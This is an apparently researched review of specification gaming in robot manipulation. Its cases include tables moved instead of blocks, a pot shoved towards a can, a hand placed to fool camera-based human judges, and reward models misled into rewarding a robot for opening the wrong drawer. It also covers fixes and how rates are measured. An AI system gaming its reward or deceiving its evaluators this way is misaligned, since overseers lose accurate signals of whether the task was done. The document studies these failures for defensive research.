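The list does not record a repair. The current documentation, Farama Foundation's *Push*, gives a fixed position for the robot's base and a starting height for the block, but does not describe how the table is attached. Its version history starts at v1, while the 2018 case concerns v0. The later entries cover a change of simulator software, a reset that did not fully restore the starting state, and starting positions that didn't match the documentation, but they don't mention the table. Somebody may have fixed the problem before v1 or without recording the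 change.

The repair would be simple. In MuJoCo, a body can move relative to the body it is attached to only if the model gives it a joint. If the table is attached directly to the floor without a joint, it stays still however hard the arm pushes.

Moving the table matters more if the policy will run on a real robot. Andrychowicz and colleagues ran their pick-and-place policy on a real arm, where it succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after they retrained it with noise in its observations. A policy that moves the table would work there only if the real table slid like the simulated one. Fixing the simulated table in place prevents the arm from learning this, but it also means that leaning on the table has no consequences in training, while a real table might tip.

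### A target attached to the table

In the same essay as the thrown hammer story, Irpan describes a friend's work training a simulated arm to reach towards a point above a table. The code defined the point relative to the table, and nothing anchored the table to the floor. The policy learned to slam the table so hard that it fell over. The target moved with it and happened to land next to the end of the arm.

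Like the hammer story, this account is second-hand. It is a little odd that a policy could learn a behavior that relied on a lucky landing, but if every episode began from the same positions, the same blow would make the table fall the same way each time.

The two cases used opposite frames of reference. Let T be the position of the table in the room.

In FetchPush, let u be the position of the block on the table, so that its position in the room is T + u. The target g is fixed in the room. The reward depends on

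‖(T + u) − g‖.

The designers expected the arm to change u, and it changed T.

In the reaching task, let e be the position of the end of the arm in the room and p the position of the target relative to the table. The reward presumably depended on

‖e − (T + p)‖.

The designer expected the arm to change e, and again it changed T. (A table that falls over also turns, which changes the direction of p, but sliding is enough to show the problem.)

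In the following example, all positions are in centimetres along a single line, and the table starts at T = 0:

| | Block task | Reaching task |
|---|---|---|
| What should move | Block, at 10 | End of the arm, at 70 |
| Target | 25, fixed in the room | 40, fixed to the table |
| Distance at the start | 15 | 30 |
| What the arm does | Slides the table by 15 | Slides the table by 30 |
| Distance afterwards | 0, because the block is now at 25 | 0, because the target is now at 70 |
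| Distance if the target used the other frame | 15 | 30 |

The last row shows that each exploit would have failed under the other designer's choice of frame. If the FetchPush target had been a mark on the table, sliding the table would have moved the block and the mark together. If the reaching target had been fixed in the room, knocking the table over would have left the target where it was. Neither frame is wrong, and both give the same distances as long as the table stays still, which both designers relied on.

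Changing the reference frame doesn't fully fix the block task. Suppose the target is a mark at 25 cm on the table and the block is at 10 cm. An arm could jerk the table back 15 cm so quickly that the block stays where it is in the room, as dishes do when a tablecloth is pulled out from under them. The block would then be on the mark, although the arm had moved only the table. Fixing the table in place rules out both versions, as does failing any episode in which the table moves.

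### Shoving the pot towards the can

Fixing a table in place is easy because nobody wants it to move. A pot on the table is harder to deal with because a robot arm can bump into a real pot, and the simulation should reflect that.

In Move Can Pot, the RoboTwin task in which some models learned to push the can, the checker tests whether the can ends up beside the pot, wherever the pot is by then. As with Irpan's table, the target is attached to something that can move. In August 2026, Deng and colleagues reported that some trained policies left the can standing and shoved the pot towards it, which they call a "shove-cheat".

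By their account, it starts when the policy uses the wrong arm. The robot should use its left arm when the can is to the left of the pot, but in some of these scenes the policy repeats the pick-up movement it has learned for the right arm. The pot is in the way, so the arm knocks it towards the can. If the pot stops in a suitable place, the checker records a success, and training makes the mistake more likely.

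Deng and colleagues measured how often this happened, which is unusual for a case of specification gaming. They counted a success as a shove-cheat if the pot had moved at least 10 cm. The count is approximate because it would include an attempt that carried the can properly but knocked the pot aside on the way, and would miss a shove of 9 cm.

They compared several training methods, all starting from the same model, which had already learned from demonstrations. Three matter here:

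- **Plain GRPO**, the method behind pushcut, discards a group of eight attempts if all of them succeed or all of them fail.
- **RL-ZVP**, which other researchers developed for language models, keeps those groups. If every attempt succeeded, it reinforces all the actions, most of all those the policy was least sure about. If every attempt failed, it discourages most strongly the actions the policy was surest about.
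- **Prism-GRPO**, Deng and colleagues' own method, also keeps most of those groups, but ranks the attempts within them by how cleanly the robot moved.

They trained each method five times with different random seeds, then tried one policy from each on a real arm:

| Method | Shove-cheats in simulation, lowest to highest of five runs | Shoves in 25 real trials | Clean successes in 25 real trials |
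|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ZVP | 0.6 to 20.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Plain GRPO | 0.7 to 7.0% | 1 | 4 |
| Prism-GRPO | 0.6 to 1.3% | 0 | 6 |

The lowest rates are almost the same, so every method had at least one run in which the policy hardly shoved the pot. The methods differ in their worst runs. Whether a policy learns to shove the pot seems to depend a good deal on chance, and five runs are not many for estimating how bad the worst case can be.

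RL-ZVP's high rate makes sense because it reinforces successes even when every attempt in a group succeeds. If all eight attempts succeed and one is a shove, plain GRPO learns nothing from the group, while RL-ZVP makes all eight more likely, including the shove. Deng and colleagues similarly suggest that RL-ZVP may reinforce the shortcut because it never assesses how the robot moved.

RL-ZVP, the method with the most cheating, also reached the highest success rate on this task. Its lead disappeared when Deng and colleagues discounted successes that involved contact with objects other than the can.

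### A score for touching the wrong things

Prism-GRPO keeps the faulty checker and adds a small score for quality:

R = success + 0.2q,

where success is 0 or 1 and q lies between 0 and 1. For Move Can Pot, the default score is

q = max(0, 1 − I/6).

Here I is the strongest impulse, in newton-seconds, that the robot exerts on anything except the can. (An impulse is a force multiplied by the time it lasts, although the paper often calls this measure "max force".) A light brush of 0.6 newton-seconds gives q = 0.9, and any blow of 6 or more gives 0. Deng and colleagues chose the cutoff of 6 before reinforcement learning, by running the starting model in 256 scenes and looking for the impulse that separated ordinary contacts from a tail of hard blows.

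Training then compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other seven. Suppose all eight attempts succeed, seven without touching the pot and one by hitting it hard. The clean attempts earn 1.2 and the shove earns 1. The shove comes out at

1 − 1.2 = −0.2,

and each clean attempt at

1.2 − (6 × 1.2 + 1)/7 ≈ +0.03.

This group makes the shove less likely. Plain GRPO would have thrown the group away.

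The score does not make shoving unprofitable in general, however. Suppose a careful attempt succeeds with probability p and touches nothing else whether it succeeds or not, while a shove succeeds with probability s and always scores q = 0. The average rewards are p + 0.2 for the careful attempt and s for the shove, so training favours care only if

p + 0.2 > s.

The score therefore counts as much as 20 percentage points of success. If shoving worked 60 per cent of the time in some scene, a careful method with a 45 per cent success rate would beat it, but one with a 30 per cent rate would not.

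A larger weight on q would widen this margin, but at a weight of 1, a robot that touches nothing and fails earns as much reward as one that succeeds with a hard blow. Deng and colleagues tried several weights and measured how much each reduced the practice needed to reach plain GRPO's best success rate, discounted for unwanted contact. On Move Can Pot, weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 reduced it by between 41 and 48 per cent. A weight of 1 reduced it by 3 per cent, and with a weight of 2 the policy never reached that rate.

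The method also depends on careful attempts succeeding more often overall. Deng and colleagues checked this by running 56 attempts in each of 256 scenes per task. On Move Can Pot, successful attempts had an average q about 0.45 higher than failed ones in the same scene. This was the smallest gap among their four tasks, perhaps because a shove counts as a success but has a low q.

Judging by its formula, the score would miss two behaviours. The first is a slow shove. The score depends on the hardest contact and not on how far the pot moves, so an arm could ease the pot across the table and keep q high. The low rates for Prism-GRPO suggest that its policies seldom learned to do this. The second is pushcut. Contact with the can is exempt because the robot has to touch it, so pushing the can along the table doesn't lower the score as long as the gripper doesn't also scrape the table.

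A designer could instead repair the checker by requiring the pot to finish within, say, 3 cm of where it started. This would catch even a slow shove while still allowing a small bump. But the designer would have to work out such a condition for each task, after noticing or guessing what the robot might move. To use the contact score, the designer only has to decide which object the robot is supposed to handle and set a threshold for hard contact, so the score can discourage some exploits that nobody has thought of.

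It does need a record of contacts, which a simulator can provide, unlike a camera. Deng and colleagues tried replacing the record with a vision-language model that was given eight frames from each attempt at a different task, lifting a pot. The model rarely reported contact when there was none, but it detected only 60 of the 108 attempts in which contact occurred.

### The shove on a real arm

The real trials ran the policies on a Piper arm with no further training. Deng and colleagues designed these trials to provoke the shove. They always put the can to the left of the pot. For each method, they picked the saved policy that shoved most in simulation among those with a success rate of about 65 per cent. The counts therefore don't show how often a typical policy would shove.

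The counts are also small. If the RL-ZVP and Prism-GRPO policies were equally prone to shoving, all five shoves would still come from just one of them about one time in 20. One shove under plain GRPO and none under Prism-GRPO is no evidence that the two differ. Deng and colleagues warn against reading much into six clean successes against four. A clean success requires only that the can end up beside the pot without a shove-cheat, so a pushed can would presumably count too.

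In the trials, the shove worked much less well on the real arm than in the simulator. A hard blow in the simulation can send the pot unrealistically far, enough to reach the can, but the same movement on the real arm shifted the pot much less. Deng and colleagues attribute this partly to real contact and partly to a safety limit that kept each joint from turning more than 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) per control step. The checker was reliable only if the pot stayed still, and the simulator's exaggerated contact made this flaw far easier to exploit. With more realistic contact, fewer of the accidental collisions would have ended in a success, so training would have reinforced fewer shoves.

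## Grasps and stacks judged from camera images, 2017 to 2026

The checks on pushes and shoves all relied on the simulator's record of where objects were. A real arm has no such record, and even in simulation somebody has to write a rule for each task. A person watching a video can usually tell a grasp from a miss without a written rule, so researchers have tried to base the reward on how an attempt looks. People made these judgements at first, and vision-language models later took over much of the work. But an arm can then earn reward for an attempt that only looks successful.

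### Training a reward model from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots at OpenAI and DeepMind without giving them a hand-written reward. Their method has three parts that run side by side:

1. The policy practises, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the reward predicted by a separate network, the reward model.
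2. The program picks pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.

To compare two clips, the program adds up the predicted reward over each of them. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the reward model predicts that the person will prefer clip 1 with probability

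P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

When two clips have equal total predicted reward, the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of three points raises it to 95 per cent. Fitting the model to people's answers therefore raises the predicted reward for whatever tends to appear in the preferred clips. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because they make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

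The method needed surprisingly few answers. With 700 comparisons per task, it nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks.

People have to keep comparing clips as training goes on. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. As the policy changes, it reaches situations that no earlier clip covered, where the reward model can be badly wrong. New comparisons can correct these errors if the person can see what is wrong.

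### The hand in front of the object

OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The policy instead held the hand between the camera and the object, which made it look to the human evaluator as if the hand was grasping the object. Krakovna and colleagues credit this case to the 2017 paper on the same research, but it appears only in the post, which gives no figures for it.

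The trick worked because a single camera image doesn't record distance. In the simplest model of a camera, a point at horizontal position x, height y and distance z appears in the image at

(f·x/z, f·y/z),

where f is a constant of the lens. Doubling x, y and z leaves the result unchanged, so all points on a straight line out from the camera land on the same spot. Suppose a ball 6 cm wide is 100 cm from the camera. A hand 80 cm from the camera can hide it completely if the hand is about 5 cm wide, even though the two are 20 cm apart. The hand looks 25 per cent larger than it would beside the ball, but that is hard to notice without something nearby for comparison.

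The policy could learn this without understanding cameras or people. Some early clips probably showed the hand lined up with the object by chance. If people preferred these to clips where the hand was clearly elsewhere, the reward model would have learned to reward lined-up positions highly. A real grasp would have looked much the same from that camera, so the harder movement would have earned little extra reward.

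In the paper's robot tasks, the reward model's inputs were numbers from the simulator, and only the people watched video. If the grasping experiment worked the same way, the model had information about the gap between hand and object that the people lacked, but their answers trained it to ignore the gap. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake. The "can't tell" option didn't prevent it either, because people who believe they are watching a grasp have no reason to choose that option.

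OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A second camera at right angles to the first should also have worked, since it would have shown the gap clearly.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can take the person's place. It receives the written instruction and frames from the attempt, and returns a score that is used as the reward.

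General-purpose models can be inaccurate at judging success from camera images without further preparation. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a nut-assembly task using only such a model's rewards. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The model often marked the task as successful too early, and training reinforced whatever the robot was doing at the time.

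In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models specifically to judge robots. Most public robot videos show successes, so the researchers created examples of failure by pairing videos with different instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut some videos short to represent partial progress. RoboReward-8B, the larger of their two models, scores attempts from 1 to 5. On their benchmark, it was off by an average of 0.67 points, compared with 0.91 for Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

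That difference affected training on a real arm that had to place a toy monkey on a towel. The arm's success rate started at 5 per cent and rose to 10 per cent with rewards from Gemini, 50 per cent with rewards from RoboReward-8B and 75 per cent with rewards from a person, in 20 trials each.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, found that a smaller RoboReward model often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. During training on a real arm, these scores ended episodes early and reinforced the mistake. The policy reached 55 per cent success, compared with 85 per cent when the researchers used their own reward model, Robometer.

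Robometer was trained on more than a million recordings, and its training included a defence against this error. Some videos were paired with the instruction from a different video, and the model was taught that the robot in them had made no progress. But two videos from a large collection usually differ in much more than which object the robot handles. If the instruction is to open a particular drawer, a model can often reject the pair because the video shows no drawer being opened, without learning to tell one drawer from another. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer cannot sense contact forces or the stability of a grasp, so it may miss such failures until they become visible.

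### The wrong drawer

*CriticHack*, from October 2026, tests whether training exploits this kind of confusion. In its drawer task, the robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. An unsuccessful attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer ends up more than 20 mm further open than it started. The researchers determined these outcomes from the simulator's state, which the reward model never received.

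The robot used a diffusion policy, which generates each short sequence of movements by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. The policy first learned from demonstrations, then went through 40 rounds of reinforcement learning, each with 126 attempts. After each attempt, Robometer estimated from eight frames the probability that the robot had done the task, and this probability was the whole reward. In control runs, the reward was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

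Before reinforcement learning, the policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. Training changed these rates as follows, in percentage points:

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success estimate | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
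| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five runs on Robometer's estimate raised both the success rate and the rate of wrong-object failures. A researcher who tracked only success would have concluded that training was going well. The completion signal produced more success with hardly any extra wrong-object failures, so the task itself did not force the two to rise together.

The published recipe subtracts one point per step, adds Robometer's progress estimate, and ends the episode once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related experiment on the same task, 89 per cent of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73 per cent of real successes. The failures also tended to pass it earlier, so opening the wrong drawer was a quick way to end the episode and stop losing points.

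The researchers then ran the trained policies on a real Franka arm, with a cabinet built to match the simulated one and no further training. Each condition had 120 trials:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained policies' wrong-object rates differ by 14.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 25 points. It is therefore fairly certain which policy has the higher rate, but the size of the difference remains uncertain. This exploit transferred to hardware better than the shoved pot did, probably because it relies on a mistake in judging images rather than on exaggerated contact in the simulator.

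### Why both outcomes grow

*CriticHack* explains the result with a standard formula. Suppose training tries to maximise the average reward minus a penalty of β times the policy's drift from its starting point, where drift is a measure called the KL divergence. If the starting policy π₀ produces an attempt τ with probability π₀(τ), the best policy produces it with probability proportional to

π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β).

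Training thus reweights what the robot already does. A smaller β means a weaker penalty, so high-scoring attempts gain more.

The following example uses the starting rates from the drawer task, assumed scores and β = 0.5:

| Outcome | Share before | Score r | exp(r/β) | Share × exp(r/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.6 | 3.32 | 57.1 | 28% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.6 | 3.32 | 46.8 | 23% |
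| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.2 | 1.49 | 102.5 | 50% |

The products add up to 206.4. Dividing each product by this total gives the final shares, which don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding. The assumed scores are close to the real ones. Robometer gave an average score of 0.64 to successes and 0.61 to wrong-object failures, which leaves about 0.18 for the other failures.

When training is light, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the attempts it competes with. In the drawer task, it competes with all the attempts, which average about 0.33 in the example. Scoring successes above wrong-object failures is therefore not enough to prevent the problem. If wrong-object failures scored 0.5, their share would still rise from 14 to 19 per cent, while at 0.2 it would fall to 12 per cent.

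The individual attempts fit this account. The researchers also trained a second starting policy on Robometer and compared 2,560 attempts before and after training. Most of the new wrong-object failures came from attempts that had previously achieved little, since 189 had been other kinds of failure and only 45 had been successes. Training also turned 302 of the other failures and 50 of the wrong-object failures into successes.

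Stronger training can lower the success rate if wrong-object failures score highest. If they score 0.7 and the other scores stay the same, success still rises from 17 to 26 per cent at β = 0.5. At β = 0.05 it falls to 14 per cent, and wrong-object failures make up nearly all the rest. Something similar happened when the researchers froze the policy's network and trained only a choice among 24 fixed noise inputs. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 while successes fell from 12 to 4, so the problem would have been visible in the success rate.

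The formula is only approximate for ordinary training, which can also create movements that the starting policy never made. With β chosen to match the observed gain in reward, it predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures for the drawer runs on Robometer. Across all eight such runs, including three repeats, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula did worse for a reward from a classifier trained on correct labels, predicting a 33-point increase in success when the robot gained 16, so it seems to predict the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

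### Why the accuracy check misses it

Researchers often test a reward model by checking how well its scores separate successes from failures. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was .850, which looks good. Between successes and wrong-object failures alone, it was only .539. The overall figure hides this because just 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer. Against the other 352, the AUROC was .914, and the weighted average is

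(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 ≈ .850.

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored above every success, the overall figure would still have been about .76.

The researchers also rescored recorded attempts with different instructions. Attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged .679 with the original instruction and .012 when the instruction was to pick up a cup. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, they averaged .747, even though the robot had opened the wrong drawer. Attempts that did open the top drawer averaged .602. Robometer's scores therefore reflected whether the robot was doing the right kind of task, but not whether it had opened the right drawer.

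Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and how well robots learned from it in simulation. That result is compatible with this one because they measured learning by the success rate, which also rose in the drawer task. A success rate doesn't distinguish an arm that fails harmlessly from one that opens the wrong drawer.

### Three arrangements of cubes

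The stacking experiment tested whether the explanation could predict a failure before training. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The success check was stricter than most position-based checks because it limited tilt and required the cube to rest on the block, without touching the gripper, for the last three control steps.

The starting policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked the red cube half of the time and the decoy the other half. It mostly chose a cube by its position, whatever its colour. Stacking the decoy therefore competed with stacking the red cube, and the comparison that mattered was between those two scores. With a decoy that was nearly the same red, Robometer's average scores were:

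| Cube on the block | Taken from position A | Taken from position B |
|---|---|---|
| Red target | .55 | .73 |
| Near-red decoy | .52 | .67 |

Taking a cube from position B added at least .15 to Robometer's score, while choosing the correct cube added no more than .06. With the target at A and the decoy at B, stacking the decoy scored .67 and stacking the target scored .55, so the researchers predicted that training would make wrong stacks more common. They predicted no increase when the two cubes were swapped. They also predicted no increase with the target at A if training used a mix of near-red and blue decoys, because Robometer scored stacks of the blue cube much lower.

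All three predictions held. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in the arrangement where the researchers expected a rise, and fell from 18 per cent to zero in the other two. When the reward was the simulator's own success signal, wrong stacks disappeared in the first arrangement as well.

With the cubes swapped, Robometer still gave higher scores to stacks from position B, but the correct cube now happened to be there, so the robot learned to stack the right one. A researcher who tested only that arrangement might have trusted the reward model elsewhere.

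*CriticHack* turns the rule into a check that researchers can run before training. They run the starting policy, label the outcome of each attempt, and compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures compete with. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and its prediction was right in all nine studies.

But the check requires someone to think of the wrong outcome in advance and know what it competes with. In the swapped arrangement, wrong stacks averaged .52 and all attempts averaged .34, so the drawer version of the rule would have raised a false alarm. The researchers avoided this because they had already worked out that the policy chose cubes by position.

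### Putting the other objects back

The fix in *CriticHack* removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After an attempt, the program reloads the simulator state for each of the eight frames. It moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named objects where they were, and renders new frames for Robometer to score. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, that drawer appears not to have moved in the new frames.

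In the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from .61 to .19, below the new overall average of .27. The average score of successes barely changed, at .61. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the score of a wrong stack fell from .67 to .01.

Training on the new scores eliminated wrong stacks in that arrangement and raised success from 19 to 82 per cent. In the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as with the completion signal. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of 120 trials and succeeded in 18.3 per cent. (These trials took place after the others, so the comparison is slightly weaker than if the researchers had mixed them.)

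The repair stops training from encouraging wrong-object failures but does little to discourage them. In the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer scored about the same as achieving nothing after the repair, and the robot still opened it about as often as before.

Two control experiments show that the improvement came from returning the objects. When the program rendered the frames again without moving anything, the number of wrong stacks still rose to between 47 and 91 out of 128. The researchers also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. This rule failed in the drawer task because the starting policy had moved another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successes. Training with the rule cut successes to 25 out of 512.

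Multiplying Robometer's score by that of a classifier trained on correct outcomes also prevented the increase in wrong-object failures, but someone had to supply the labels. Training more gently only slowed the increase. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction made the ranking worse, because successes scored higher under the wrong instruction. The researchers recommend training future reward models on examples of the same action performed on a different object in the same scene.

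Re-rendering needs a simulator that can restore earlier states, although the trained policy can run on a real arm. It also protects only against the arm moving objects that the instruction doesn't mention. In Move Can Pot, the task names both the can and the pot, so the program would leave the pot wherever the arm had pushed it. Re-rendering would not have helped with the simulated hand of 2017 either, because that hand earned its reward without moving the object.

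## How the cases were collected and how well each is documented

*CriticHack* documents the wrong-drawer case with repeated training runs, hundreds of test episodes and a comparison with a correct reward. The older cases lack comparable evidence. Most people know them from two collections, and the original record of a case may be a clause in a paper, a short video or someone's memory of a talk.

### The anthology of digital evolution

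Researchers who evolve programs had long traded stories about odd results, mostly in their labs and at conferences. Lehman and colleagues wanted to write the stories down before they were lost or garbled. The organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists and chose from 90 submissions. What they call a "greatest hits" collection has 32 anecdotes about the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the accounts are first-hand. The preprint appeared in 2018 and the journal version in 2020.

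The anecdotes fell roughly into four categories:

- Misspecified fitness functions, where the score measures something other than what the experimenter had in mind.
- Unintended debugging, where evolution exploits a fault nobody knew about. In one simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier, the evolved brakes created forces so large that the stored number rolled over to zero, which earned a perfect score.
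- Exceeded expectations, where the solution is legitimate but the experimenter had not thought of it or had thought it impossible.
- Convergence with biology, where evolved programs come to resemble something in nature. Some self-copying programs, for example, became parasites that ran their neighbours' copying code.

One case of a misspecified fitness function closely resembles the flipped Lego brick. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then measured the height of whichever block had started closest to the ground. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot into the air. Scores improved almost tenfold without any jumping. As with the brick, the code tracked one point on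 a body that could turn over. Krcah's work dates from 2008, nine years before the brick case, but the anthology came out after the brick case.

Lehman and colleagues put the forced-open gripper under unintended debugging along with the dead motor, although the gripper had no bug.

The anthology describes what happened in more detail than how often it happened. It doesn't give the number of runs that produced the whipping arm or the forced grasp. Counts were possible for stories that came from planned experiments with repeated runs. In one such experiment, digital organisms evolved a difficult logic function in about half of the populations.

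### Krakovna's list

Krakovna started *Specification Gaming Examples* in April 2018 with 30 entries gathered from earlier lists. Krakovna and colleagues put the number at around 60 in an April 2020 post. A copy of the list stored in April 2024 had 62 entries, only one with a source from after 2019. The list's introduction still included an invitation to submit new examples in March 2026, according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*.

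Anyone can submit an example through an online form. Krakovna decides whether it fits the definition and often clarifies or shortens the description. The behaviour has to be clearly a hack, not just a poor solution. This is probably why the list doesn't include the arm that whipped itself round, since it did reach its target.

By the time the list had about 50 entries, Krakovna had spent around ten hours on it, or about 12 minutes per entry. That is enough time to edit a summary but not to inspect the reward code or repeat an experiment. The quality of an entry therefore depends on its source. Many of the sources are research papers, but one is a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards, and another is a comment on a discussion site.

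The two collections also overlap. Fourteen of the 62 entries come from the anthology, so the gripper case is a single piece of evidence even though it appears in both.

About half a dozen entries concern a robot handling an object. One of these, a 2019 experiment, belongs with the camera cases. An arm was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker, and its reward was the probability of success estimated by a classifier trained on images. The arm moved in a peculiar way that was not in the classifier's training images, and the estimate went to 1.0 though the arm had not completed the task.

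### The record behind each case

The records for the main manipulation cases are very uneven:

| Case | Kind of record | How often it happened | Reward or success check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with a dead motor, 1996 | First-hand account in Lehman and colleagues | Not given | Goal described, no formula |
| Gripper forced open, about 2015 | First-hand account with snapshots and a video | Not given | Goal described, no formula |
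| Flipped brick, 2017 | One clause in Popov and colleagues and a video | Not given | Reward table, but not the faulty code |
| Hand in front of the object, 2017 | OpenAI blog post with an animation | Not given | Learned from people's answers |
| Table moved in FetchPush, 2018 | Issue report, known from one sentence in *Specification Gaming Examples* | Not given | Public code |
| Thrown hammer and toppled table, 2018 | Second-hand accounts in Irpan's essay | Not given | Described from memory |
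| Can pushed instead of lifted, 2025 | Paper with pictures | Not given | Conditions described in a later paper |
| Pot shoved towards the can, 2026 | Rates measured by Deng and colleagues | 0.6 to 20.0%, depending on method and run | Conditions described |
| Wrong drawer opened, 2026 | Rates measured in *CriticHack* | 14% before training on Robometer, 25% after | Exact thresholds |

Popov and colleagues trained ten arms for each condition in their main results and plotted the best and worst. For the flipped brick, they don't say how many arms flipped it or whether those arms later stopped. If all ten ended up flipping the brick, the faulty reward made that outcome almost certain, but if one arm flipped it for a while and then learned to stack, the fault was minor.

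Without the exact code, readers had no way to notice that the 2020 post misdescribed the reward. The entry in the list now gives the correct height threshold. By contrast, the reward code for FetchPush is public, and somebody with the original version of the task could train 20 arms and count how many move the table.

A single case is very weak evidence of how often specification gaming happens. If a researcher trains one arm and it games the reward, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of such runs that would do the same is 2.5 to 100 per cent. This calculation requires knowing the number of runs. If the researcher trained an unknown number of arms and mentioned only the one that gamed the reward, there is no useful lower limit.

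### Why the lists can't give a rate

Let N be the number of policies that people have trained, f the share that game their reward, and s the share of those that somebody notices, submits and gets accepted. If each entry stands for one policy, the length of the list is

L = N × f × s.

The list contains 62 cases, but the total number of policies and the share of gaming cases that reached the list are unknown. With an invented total of 100,000 policies, gaming would occur in 6.2 per cent of them if one case in 100 reached the list, and in 0.62 per cent if one in ten did.

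The share s also differs between kinds of exploit. Krakovna has said that the list caught on partly because people enjoy these stories. If one in ten funny exploits gets submitted and one in 1,000 dull ones, a funny kind would appear on the list 100 times as often as an equally common dull kind. So even the mix of cases on the list is a poor guide to what usually goes wrong. Publicity also affects what gets submitted. A commenter in *specification gaming examples in ai*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, reports that recent attention had brought in a number of new submissions.

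Popov and colleagues describe three failures in one sentence, and their video shows examples, but only the flip is on Krakovna's list. The awkward grip may have been too ordinary a mistake to qualify. The omission of the arm that kept holding its brick is harder to explain, because the arm was collecting reward while avoiding the task. It may have been left out because it is less entertaining to watch.

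People can only submit exploits that someone has noticed. Krcah looked at the jumping creatures because their scores were suspiciously high, and the dead motor was discovered because evolution was suspiciously slow. When an exploit leaves the success rate looking normal, as in the wrong-drawer case, nobody has a reason to watch the video.

These effects don't all bias the record in the same direction. Funny exploits get more than their share of attention, but researchers also fix a great many bugs without reporting them, so the total could be far larger than the lists suggest. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. This is an informed impression rather than a count, but it deserves some weight.

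In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also treat published cases of models exploiting their tests as examples from particular set-ups, not as estimates of how common such exploits are. One sound case is enough to show that an exploit can happen, and the lists are good evidence of that.

### Counting exploits run by run

To calculate a rate, researchers have to decide whether to count attempts or training runs. Deng and colleagues found very different shove rates in runs that differed only in their random seed, so testing one trained policy thousands of times would measure that policy's rate very precisely but wouldn't predict the rate in the next run. When studying whether a reward leads to gaming, each run is roughly one observation, however many attempts it contains.

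*CriticHack* handles this by comparing whole runs. The five drawer runs on Robometer's estimate and the five on the completion signal can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. If every Robometer run ends with a larger increase in wrong-object failures than every completion run, only that division and its mirror image produce so large a difference. The chance of getting it from random labels is then

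p = 2/252 ≈ .008,

which is the value *CriticHack* reports. With three runs of each kind there are only 20 divisions, so p could not fall below .10 however clear the difference was.

The rule for identifying an exploit can also change the measured rate. *CriticHack*'s count of wrong-object failures leaves out successful attempts that also opened the wrong drawer, so the researchers separately counted every attempt that opened it, successful or not. By this measure, the increase was 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and 5.0 with the completion signal. The effect held at every distance they tried as the threshold for counting the wrong drawer as opened, from 5 to 40 mm.

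The study includes runs where nothing went wrong, which a list of examples would leave out. Across 20 smaller experiments covering both tasks and two reward models, wrong-object failures increased in 11.

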